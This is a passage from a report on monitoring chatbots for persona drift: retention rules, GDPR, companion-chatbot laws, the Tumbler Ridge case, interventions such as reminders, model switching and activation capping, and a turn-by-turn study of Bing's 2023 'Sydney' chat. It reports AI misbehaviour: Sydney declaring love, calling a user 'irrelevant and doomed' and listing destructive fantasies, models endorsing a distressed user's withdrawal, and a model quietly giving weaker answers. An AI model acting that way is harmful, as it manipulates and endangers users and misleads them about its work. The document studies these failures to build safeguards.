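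| Removal of deleted chats | Within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Within 30 days, with similar exceptions | Does not cover chats that people have reviewed |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer if security requires it | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |

Users can shorten some of these retention periods. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours if the user turns off the setting that saves activity. If users let Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude, it keeps those chats longer, for up to five years, in a form that does not identify the users.

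Only Anthropic's terms give a separate retention period for scores, which applies when its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy. Anthropic can keep the score for five years after the text is deleted. During that time, nobody can reread the conversation to check whether the flag was a mistake. For a drift monitor, it would be better to delete the score before the text, because someone could make a damaging guess about a user from the score alone, and the text might show that the guess is wrong.

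A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, during The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told users that it normally deletes such chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. A court could similarly order a company to keep monitoring scores, but only those its software had stored.

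### Zero-retention contracts

Businesses that use a model through its API can negotiate stricter privacy terms. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. Customers with a zero-retention agreement can have the prompts and replies left out. After giving notice, OpenAI can withdraw that protection from a particular customer's use of a model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let people review it.

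Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a zero-retention agreement means the company does not store prompts or replies after answering, but it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can have a record of a conversation's scores without the text.

Google Cloud may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

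All three companies also briefly store the keys and values that a model computes from its activations at each layer, so that the model need not process the same text twice. OpenAI may keep them in encrypted form on its graphics-processor machines for up to 24 hours, and Anthropic holds them in memory. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, some Gemini models keep them in encrypted storage for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leak of these stored keys and values as one way an attacker might get the data their program needs, although their tests used the activations themselves.

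Retention periods have become longer for the most capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required customers of its Mythos and Fable models to accept 30 days of retention, with exceptions for some organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. Employees can't read the retained text by default. Approved reviewers may read it when, for example, software flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

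That reason applies less to drift. A monitor for drift within one conversation needs only a running total, which it can delete when the conversation ends. The reason to keep something longer is to detect drift across conversations, as when a user returns to the same companion every night and starts a new conversation each time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also designed systems that look for patterns without their own staff reading the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one in which the business customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. Software examines related interactions together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts likewise go to the customer, whose staff investigate.

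These systems look for serious misuse and protect the organisation that pays for the model. If an operator used the same design to detect drift, an employee who confided in a chatbot at work could set off an alert to their employer.

### Improving a probe requires real conversations

An operator that discards every conversation cannot measure how often its monitor is wrong. Someone has to read flagged conversations to count false alarms, and label them to retrain the probe. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations, even when the user has not agreed to training in general.

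Measuring how many harmful conversations the monitor misses is more intrusive, because reviewers have to read conversations it did not flag. In the earlier illustration, 100 of a million conversations became harmful and the monitor caught 80. The other 20 are among roughly 999,400 unflagged conversations, so reviewers reading at random would go through about 50,000 private conversations for each miss they found. They could start with conversations that scored just below the threshold, but would then learn little about failures that the probe scores low.

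Operators can reduce the intrusion by removing names before anyone reads the chats. Google, for example, separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This helps less with intimate conversations, where someone may mention a spouse, a town and an illness in a single message, because those details together could identify them.

Consent is a better basis for reading users' conversations. Ding and colleagues, for example, used sessions that people had donated. But donors are self-selected, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to volunteer. An operator could build the first probe from simulated and donated conversations, then ask users after an alarm whether a reviewer may read that one conversation. The operator would learn less than if it could read any conversation without asking, and its error estimates would be less certain.

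### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a score linked to an account. Article 5 requires an operator to use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. An operator can meet these requirements much more easily by discarding each score after a reply than by storing it for years.

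Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that the article also protects data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A stored drift score might therefore be health data if someone could infer from it that a user is depressed. An operator that used the score to decide who needed a crisis line would have a weak argument that the score describes the model, not the user.

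For European users, Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground for processing Gemini chats for safety and to detect abuse. The GDPR accepts that ground for ordinary personal data, but it is not sufficient for health data. If an operator's monitoring scores counted as health data, the operator would probably need the user's explicit consent or a specific law permitting the processing. The GDPR also allows health data to be processed to protect someone's life, but only when the user is unable to consent.

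Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Interrupting one chat about a novel probably wouldn't have such an effect, but closing an account someone depends on might. An operator can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software flags. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

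Where an exception allows such a decision, the user can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. That is hard if the operator has deleted the conversation. The operator could leave the text in the user's own chat history and let the user choose whether to submit it with an appeal.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, pushes operators towards more detection. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take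 a break.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. New York has a similar law that requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal ideation.

Neither law requires a probe, since a text classifier can recognise a suicidal message. Both laws focus on what the user expresses, whereas a drift monitor checks how the model behaves. Operators also do not need to store scores by account for the annual report, because a running count of referrals would be enough. But SB 243 lets injured users sue, which gives operators a reason to keep evidence that their protocol worked.

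### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Police counted about 25 other people injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

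OpenAI had banned the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, reports that automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. The company said in Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) that it considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. She later opened a second account. OpenAI found it only after the police named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

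OpenAI contacted the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them sooner, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In a letter quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI said it would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today.

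The existing detector found the account eight months before the attack, so a better detector would not have solved the main problem. The dispute is over what the operator should have done next, and no one can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. The ban did little to keep the user off ChatGPT, and catching banned users who return requires the operator to keep more identifying data about everyone.

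The case against wider disclosure is strong. Many users write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts they will never act on, and a visit from the police can be frightening and sometimes dangerous. Users who fear such a visit may stop talking about those thoughts at all. The families of the dead can answer that OpenAI knew something the police may not have known and didn't report it. Other professions accept limits to confidentiality. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. But an operator often has only a transcript and a score, without a therapist's knowledge of the person or chance to ask another question.

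The duty of care most clearly supports computing a score and using it within the conversation, where nobody else learns anything. It can also justify telling the police about a specific threat if a trained person has read the user's words and the operator has published its threshold. The operator should not use a drift score in that decision, because a chatbot's loss of its usual character is not evidence that the user plans to hurt anyone.

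## What can be done when the monitor fires?

When the monitor fires, an operator can record the alarm and leave the conversation alone, change how the model answers, or show the user a helpline. More drastic responses include ending the conversation or bringing in another person. Telling the police is an extreme response, and most alarms call for much less. The options below are ordered roughly from mild to severe, and a false alarm does more damage when the response is more severe.

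### Recording the alarm

The mildest response is to log the alarm and let the conversation continue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists later analysis of misuse patterns among the safeguards for Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models.

When reviewers read flagged conversations only afterward, false alarms have no visible effect on users, but reviewers also find real problems too late to help the person involved. If a chatbot tells someone on Saturday to stop taking their medication and a reviewer reads the conversation on Monday, the reviewer can protect only later users.

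### Reminding the model of its role

Software can add a short reminder to the model's input before the next reply, such as a summary of its original instructions. Anthropic has used such reminders in Claude. *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a critical blog post by Codependent AI, quotes what it describes as Claude's leaked system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. According to this text, Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Unverified copies of the reminder that users have posted contain instructions to skip flattery, avoid emojis and not support self-destructive behaviour. Anthropic can add other reminders when a message triggers a classifier, and a drift monitor could trigger reminders in the same way.

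A badly worded reminder can damage a good conversation. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* describes users who were working well with Claude until the reminders appeared in its visible reasoning and it became critical, distant and suspicious. The article is a polemic, and complaints can't show how many other conversations the reminders improved.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a monitor makes reminders more effective. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, the models gradually stopped showing the symptoms. After every four messages, four judge models rated the latest ones on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

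The researchers sent the model three kinds of message. The first was a fixed two-sentence reminder of its persona, and the second repeated the full persona description. For the third, a separate model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote a new instruction about whatever had changed. The researchers sent the two fixed messages either on a schedule or when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. They sent the tailored instruction only when the score had moved that far.

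| Message | Timing | Median number sent | Average score, first and last check | Reduction in drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 27.5 → 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Schedule | 3 | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift detected | 5 | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Schedule | 3 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When drift detected | 4 | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
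| Tailored instruction | When drift detected | 3 | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

The last column shows how fast scores fell after the second check, when the messages could first have an effect. Without any message, scores fell by about 2.4 points per check. Drift continued in every condition, even with tailored instructions.

Using the monitor only to time a fixed message gave no clear overall advantage over a schedule, and it sent at least as many messages. Leins and colleagues suggest that such a monitor reacts late because it fires only after the model has drifted, while a schedule can act earlier. Each message was visible to the model for only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. In the scheduled conditions, scores fell by about five points between checks when no message was sent, but changed by less than one point when one was.

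The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of tailored instructions. The model that wrote them saw the same 18 ratings that determined the final score, so it may have steered the student toward scoring well on those ratings. The models that played the students also served as judges. And the experiment used text to measure drift from an assigned character, not from a model's default one.

Still, the result suggests that a monitor should report what has changed as well as how much. For instance, if activations rise along a sycophancy vector, the model could be told to stop agreeing with everything the user claims.

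### Offering a fresh start

The service can suggest a new chat, which removes the old messages from the model's input. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the number of turns in a Bing conversation, which forced every user who reached the limit to start a new chat. A user can also edit an earlier message and restart the chat from there. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* recommends editing a message that set off a safeguard, because the safeguard may fire again while the original request is still in the chat.

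Starting a new chat can undo only drift caused by the conversation history. In tests by Moore and colleagues, cutting a long history to 20 messages would have prevented only about a quarter of the failures to discourage self-harm. If the user's latest message causes the drift, the same message can cause it again in the new chat.

Restarting the conversation also removes warning signs. Suppose a user says she wants to die and, after a restart, asks how strong her sleeping tablets are. Without the earlier message, the question looks ordinary.

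OpenAI has built a partial remedy, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Its safety summaries are short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to another for a limited time. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a relative gain of 39% could take a model from 10% safe responses to about 14%, or from 60% to about 83%.

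The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead the model to wrongly treat a user as suicidal in several later chats.

### Handing over to another model

The service can continue the conversation but send it to a different model for the next reply. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon do this when its system detected signs of acute distress. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, would then reply, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

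By the end of that month OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

Many paying users were furious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. According to The Decoder, even harmless romantic language in stories sometimes changed the model's behaviour. It also reported that some complaints came from neurodivergent users and people under stress who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts. A user who found GPT-5 answering under the name GPT-4o called the substitution a betrayal in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

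Anthropic also switches models automatically, but to limit dangerous capabilities rather than to protect distressed users. The table compares OpenAI's routing at launch with Anthropic's switching for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in October 2026.

| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensitive or emotional topics | Riskier cybersecurity requests; for Opus 5.5, also some biology and AI development |
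| Replacement | A reasoning model or a GPT-5 version for such topics | A less capable Claude model |
| Duration | One message at a time | The rest of the chat, unless the user switches back |
| Notice | If the user asks | A notice, and a label on the reply |
| Opting out | Not possible | Possible, but the chat then pauses |

Anthropic once tried a hidden safeguard and abandoned it. According to a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, reported by Fortune in June (2026), the model would give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling users. After an outcry, the company made these requests switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that a hidden safeguard had been quicker to release because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, but it called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy is even harder to justify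 for a drift monitor, because most of the users it affects are not attacking anything.

Because a switched user still gets an answer, an operator can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to fire on many requests that were probably harmless. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then cut biology-related switches by about 85% with a new classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users still complained that the filters blocked many software tasks, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*.

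The longer the switch lasts, the more replies a false alarm affects. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of replies, in conversations of 50 replies each. If each alarm switches the model for one reply, users get the wrong model for 0.05% of replies. If the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation, a false alarm affects about 25 replies on average, and users get the wrong model for roughly 1.3% of replies. But switching back after one reply could return a distressed user to the model that had just gone wrong.

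Switching to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from what the model knows. If the model has drifted, the user needs a replacement less prone to drift, which may be hard to find. The replacement receives the old conversation, including the bad replies, as if it had written them, and models in that position often failed in the tests by Moore and colleagues. An operator would have to test the replacement on conversations that had already gone wrong as well as on new ones.

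### Correcting the activations

Operators can also keep the same model and change its activations as it writes. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which prevents the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum. For each token, at each of several layers, software updates the activation h:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the minimum. If the projection is above τ, the smaller of ⟨h, v⟩ − τ and 0 is 0, so h doesn't change.

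If the projection is −1 and τ is 2, the difference is −3. This is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3v from h, which is the same as adding 3v. Since v has length 1, the projection rises by 3, from −1 to 2.

Capping changes only the part of the activation that lies along the axis. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, an activation of (−1, 5) becomes (2, 5). The second number stays at 5, even if it distinguishes a demon from an angel.

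The capping formula checks every token, so it needs no separate alarm. It can act mid-sentence, before a monitor that averages over whole replies has a score. An operator could turn capping on only after a monitor fires, but the researchers kept it on for all tokens in their tests.

#### Choosing the minimum

To set the minimum, τ, the researchers used the projections of about 912,000 responses they had generated to map the models' characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, along with different groups of neighbouring layers. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. The best groups were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

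The paper adds that the default character's average projection is also close to the 25th percentile. But the default lies near the top of the scale, and most of the responses were role-play, so the percentiles were probably counted from the Assistant end. That would put about three-quarters of the responses below the minimum.

Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. With a minimum close to the default's average, capping intervenes more often than that description suggests. If ordinary activations are spread evenly around that average, capping would adjust about half of them, though mostly by small amounts.

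#### Fewer harmful answers

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. It did not reduce performance on the four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

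Many attacks still worked with capping. Without it, the attack prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction leaves 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the settings using these prompts and benchmarks, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. None of the benchmarks tested whether a capped model could still write convincing fiction, the ability that capping seems most likely to harm.

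#### The replayed conversations

The evidence that capping prevents harm from drift comes from a few individual conversations, which the researchers replayed with capping switched on.

| Conversation | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| A user comes to believe that Qwen is conscious, and relatives worry | Qwen denied that the user was losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer | Qwen was more cautious about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour |
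| A user tells Qwen about a trauma and withdraws from other people | Qwen promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide | Qwen offered support and gently suggested contact with others |
| A user becomes attached to Llama and wants to leave the world behind | Llama endorsed the idea | Llama recognised signs of serious distress |

The researchers replayed the user's messages unchanged, which makes the two versions easy to compare. But the user wrote the later messages in response to the uncapped model. A user who received cautious replies early on might have calmed down, argued or left. The replays therefore show that a capped model can respond better to a user who has already reached an extreme state, but not whether capping would have stopped the user from reaching it.

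The researchers also used these conversations to check their chosen settings, so the conversations are not an independent test. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies are the best way to treat someone at risk.

#### When capping goes wrong

Capping could flatten a novelist's dialogue or undo a persona a company chose for its product. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's average reply in some languages is already below the published minimum, so capping could interfere constantly in those languages. It may also fail unnoticed. Ding and colleagues, for example, restored Qwen's projection but not its manner, so an operator that used capping would still need to check the text.

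Users can't see capping either, so an operator that applied it without telling them could face the same objections Anthropic faced over Fable 5's hidden safeguard. So far, the public can chat with a standard model and a capped one in a research demonstration. Lu and colleagues call moving capping into production an open challenge.

### Showing crisis resources

A service can display a helpline number beside the chat or train the model to offer one in its replies. Displaying the number beside the chat is safer after drift because it doesn't depend on a model that has just behaved badly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

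Showing a helpline message by mistake does less harm than closing a chat by mistake, so an operator can set a lower threshold for the message. OpenAI accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss too many people in danger. But someone who mentions a dead parent every evening and gets the same helpline number each time may feel unheard, or learn to ignore the number before they need it.

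The system should decide whether to show a crisis line number based on what the user has written, not how far the model has drifted. A suicidal user needs the number even if the model is behaving perfectly, while a philosopher doesn't need it just because the chatbot has become mystical.

### Ending the conversation

The service can also refuse any further messages in a chat. Claude has been able to do this since August 2025 (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude decides when to do so itself, without a separate monitor. It may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message.

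Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats mainly in case the models can suffer, not as a safeguard against drift. It instructs Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

That exception covers many of the conversations most likely to trigger a drift monitor. Ending a chat after drift would also be harder to justify than ending one with an abusive user, because the model is at fault and the user, perhaps a novelist, would lose a working session.

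Ending a chat is also weak protection if the user can immediately open another. To prevent that, an operator would have to block the account, and a false alarm would then cut the user off from the entire service.

### Calling in a person

An alarm can send the conversation to a staff member, who may then alert someone outside the company, as in ChatGPT's trusted-contact system. In September 2025, OpenAI announced alerts to parents of teenagers in acute distress.

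A human reviewer can recognize irony or fiction that the monitor has wrongly flagged as dangerous. But review takes time, and a reviewer who opens the case an hour later can't take back a harmful reply. A mistaken alert can also cause harm, for example if it goes to a parent who is causing the child's distress.

Reviewing every alarm would also take many people. At the earlier illustration's rate of 580 alarms per million conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day would have 5,800 alarms a day to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 970 hours, which would require about 120 people working eight-hour shifts. If each conversation had 50 replies and the same false positive rate applied to each reply instead of to the whole conversation, the service would need more than 5,000 people. Any large service would therefore need a cascade to screen the alarms before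 staff saw them.

### The risk of abandoning someone in distress

When someone has just written about wanting to die, closing the chat is the most obvious way to abandon them, but suddenly switching them to a colder model or sending a standard helpline message could feel much the same. Some users described ChatGPT's newer models as distant, or like a therapist trying too hard to keep emotional distance. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that even people without delusions form powerful bonds with these models, and that companies should normally give several months' warning before withdrawing one.

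An operator that lets the conversation continue unchanged for fear of seeming cold can do more harm than one that interrupts it. If the model has begun to encourage suicide, each further reply adds to the danger, and the user's attachment to the model makes those replies more persuasive.

The operator can avoid both outcomes by withholding the dangerous reply and letting the conversation continue. It could have a more reliable model answer the same message and tell the user plainly that a different model is responding. The new reply should address what the user just said, and a helpline number could appear beside it.

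OpenAI has published an example of a reply that might work. In it, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the user's fear but says clearly that no aircraft can do this. It suggests some calming exercises, offers a crisis number and mentions friends and doctors the user could talk to. It then asks which part feels most frightening, so the user has a reason to keep talking.

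How people fare after such a reply is much less certain. OpenAI's clinicians and automated graders judged what the models wrote, and the capping experiments used scripted messages. To find out whether a handover or a closed chat leaves people safer, an operator would need to follow up with consenting users, ideally through clinicians with no stake in the result.

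## Would it have interrupted Bing Chat in February 2023?

On 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. It declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. The newspaper published the full transcript, so anyone can use it to consider when a drift monitor would have fired and what the alarm would have changed. Nobody has published Bing's activations, so part of the answer has to come from experiments on other models.

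### The launch and the long chats

The new Bing combined a search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft released it to a wider audience on 7 February, and strange replies began to circulate almost at once, as Willison (2023) recalls in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports an exchange in which Bing insisted that the latest Avatar film was not out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user disagreed, Bing called them "wrong, confused, and rude". Stratechery quotes replies to Marvin von Hagen, who had posted Bing's hidden instructions on Twitter. Bing described him as a potential threat and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

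Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots like these and wanted to test the limits of what Bing would write. McGregor (2023) reproduces the transcript in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. The conversation had 61 turns, where a turn is a message from Roose and the reply to it. The table shows where the conversation changed.

| Turn | Roose's message | Bing's reply |
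|---|---|---|
| 6 | How do you feel about your rules? | It felt good about them |
| 12 | What stresses you out? | Harmful requests, which made it feel sad and angry |
| 15 | What is your "shadow self", the dark side that Carl Jung thought everyone hides? | It doubted that it had one, then speculated about what it might be |
| 16 | Describe it, as unfiltered as possible | A monologue about breaking its rules, being free and destroying whatever it wanted |
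| 21 | What destructive act would it enjoy? | A list, which then vanished |
| 24 | The same question, as a hypothetical | A similar list, which stayed |
| 25 | What is its darkest fantasy? | A deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, which then vanished |
| 39 | How would you hack into any system? | The start of an explanation, which then vanished |
| 44 | Please tell me your secret | It was called Sydney, and it was in love with him |
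| 53 | I'm married | He did not love his spouse |
| 59 | Help me buy a rake | Ordinary shopping advice |
| 61 | I get the feeling you want to go on talking | It wanted to love him and be loved |

The chat left Roose "deeply unsettled", Fortune (2023) reported. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft acknowledged in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in the wrong tone. In Roose's chat, the question about Jung happened to be the fifteenth. Microsoft's explanations were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's request. The first explanation suggests a gradual build-up, while the second suggests a reaction to the latest message.

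On 17 February, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Roose's chat had 122 messages. If Microsoft's count includes both sides of the conversation, 50 messages are 25 turns.

### Complaints before the launch

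Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a very similar case that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had already reported on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. A Microsoft chatbot called Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble the ones that users published in February. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) notes the same arguing and gaslighting in both sets of replies.

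Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it, according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, later said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

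It isn't clear how closely the chatbot in India matched the one Microsoft launched. Microsoft said it began testing there in late 2020 with earlier models. But The New Yorker has since reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If Gupta was using an early GPT-4, the complaint described a fault in the product Microsoft was about to launch. If Gupta was using an older model, the same fault had appeared in two generations, which is also a reason to expect it in the next.

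A live monitor might have helped most during these tests. Parakhin's team relied on users to complain, and the complaints went to a forum where nobody recognised them. Software could have scored every test conversation and sent the strangest hundred to a reviewer each week, whether or not Gupta found the right place to complain. It would not have needed activations, because a text classifier would almost certainly have caught a reply telling a user that nobody will care about them.

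### Could anyone have built the probe?

By 2023, researchers had been training linear probes for years, but nobody had published a direction for measuring a chatbot's character. Persona vectors appeared in 2025 and the Assistant Axis in 2026. The method for finding the axis is simple enough that a team could have thought of it earlier, but they would first have had to suspect that a chatbot's character could drift during an ordinary conversation and that one direction in its activations would track the drift.

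The team would also have needed access to the activations. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports that Microsoft built its system, Prometheus, from Bing's search results and OpenAI's next GPT model. Nobody appears to have said publicly whether Microsoft's engineers could read that model's activations or had to ask OpenAI. The two companies worked closely, so they could probably have arranged access.

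Training data would have been a bigger obstacle. Hanna Wallach, who led research on measuring harmful content for Bing Chat, described her team's method in a Microsoft Research podcast. The team first listed harms drawn from social science and linguistics, such as stereotyping and demeaning people. It then wrote question templates with blanks to fill from word lists, so that one template could produce many questions, each aimed at a particular harm. Human experts, and later GPT-4, judged Bing's answers against guidelines based on the same list.

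This method measures the listed harms systematically, but a probe trained on its labels would have learned to detect stereotyping. Nothing in that training would have made it fire when Bing told a married man that he was in love with it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) also describes simulations of whole conversations. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a program played the user, so the experts had to think of a kind of conversation before it could be simulated. The document describes an updated version of the system, so Microsoft may have added the simulations after February.

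The Assistant Axis needs no list of harms, but it would have had to be built from Bing's own normal replies. The instructions that users extracted from Bing told it to identify as "Bing Search" rather than as an assistant, and to be entertaining and engaging. McGregor warns that the extracted text may not match the real instructions, but the chatbot's cheerful tone and constant emojis suggest that the two are close. An axis built from a plain assistant's replies might have scored many of Bing's everyday replies as drift.

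### At which turn would the score have fallen?

In the Assistant Axis experiments, the lowest projections often came just after questions that pressed a model to reflect on itself or describe its feelings. Roose asked his first such question at turn 6, then asked about anxiety at turn 11 and stress at turn 12. If Bing's model behaved like the three models in those experiments, its projection would probably have dipped during these turns and fallen sharply at turn 16, when Roose asked it to speak as its shadow self. That request combined a question about feelings with an invitation to play a role.

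The cumulative sum might have set off an alarm with the same invented settings as before (a normal score of 3, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 2). Suppose the replies from turn 6 to turn 14 score 2.4, the reply about Jung at turn 15 scores 2.0 and the monologue at turn 16 scores 1.0. The first nine replies add 0.1 each, bringing the sum to 0.9. The reply about Jung raises it to 1.4, and the monologue raises it to 2.9, which exceeds the limit and sets off the alarm. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would also set off an alarm at turn 16.

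Small differences in the early scores would change when the alarm goes off. If the replies from turn 6 score 2.2 instead of 2.4, each adds 0.3, and the sum passes 2 at turn 12. At that point Bing had written only that rude users made it feel sad and angry. An alarm at turn 12 would have given more warning, but the same setting would interrupt many people who ask a chatbot about its feelings out of curiosity and go no further.

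How much warning an alarm at turn 16 would have given depends on which reply counts as the first harmful one:

| First harmful reply | Turn | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The monologue about breaking free | 16 | 0 turns |
| The first list of destructive acts | 21 | 5 turns |
| The declaration of love | 44 | 28 turns |
| The claim that he did not love his spouse | 53 | 37 turns |

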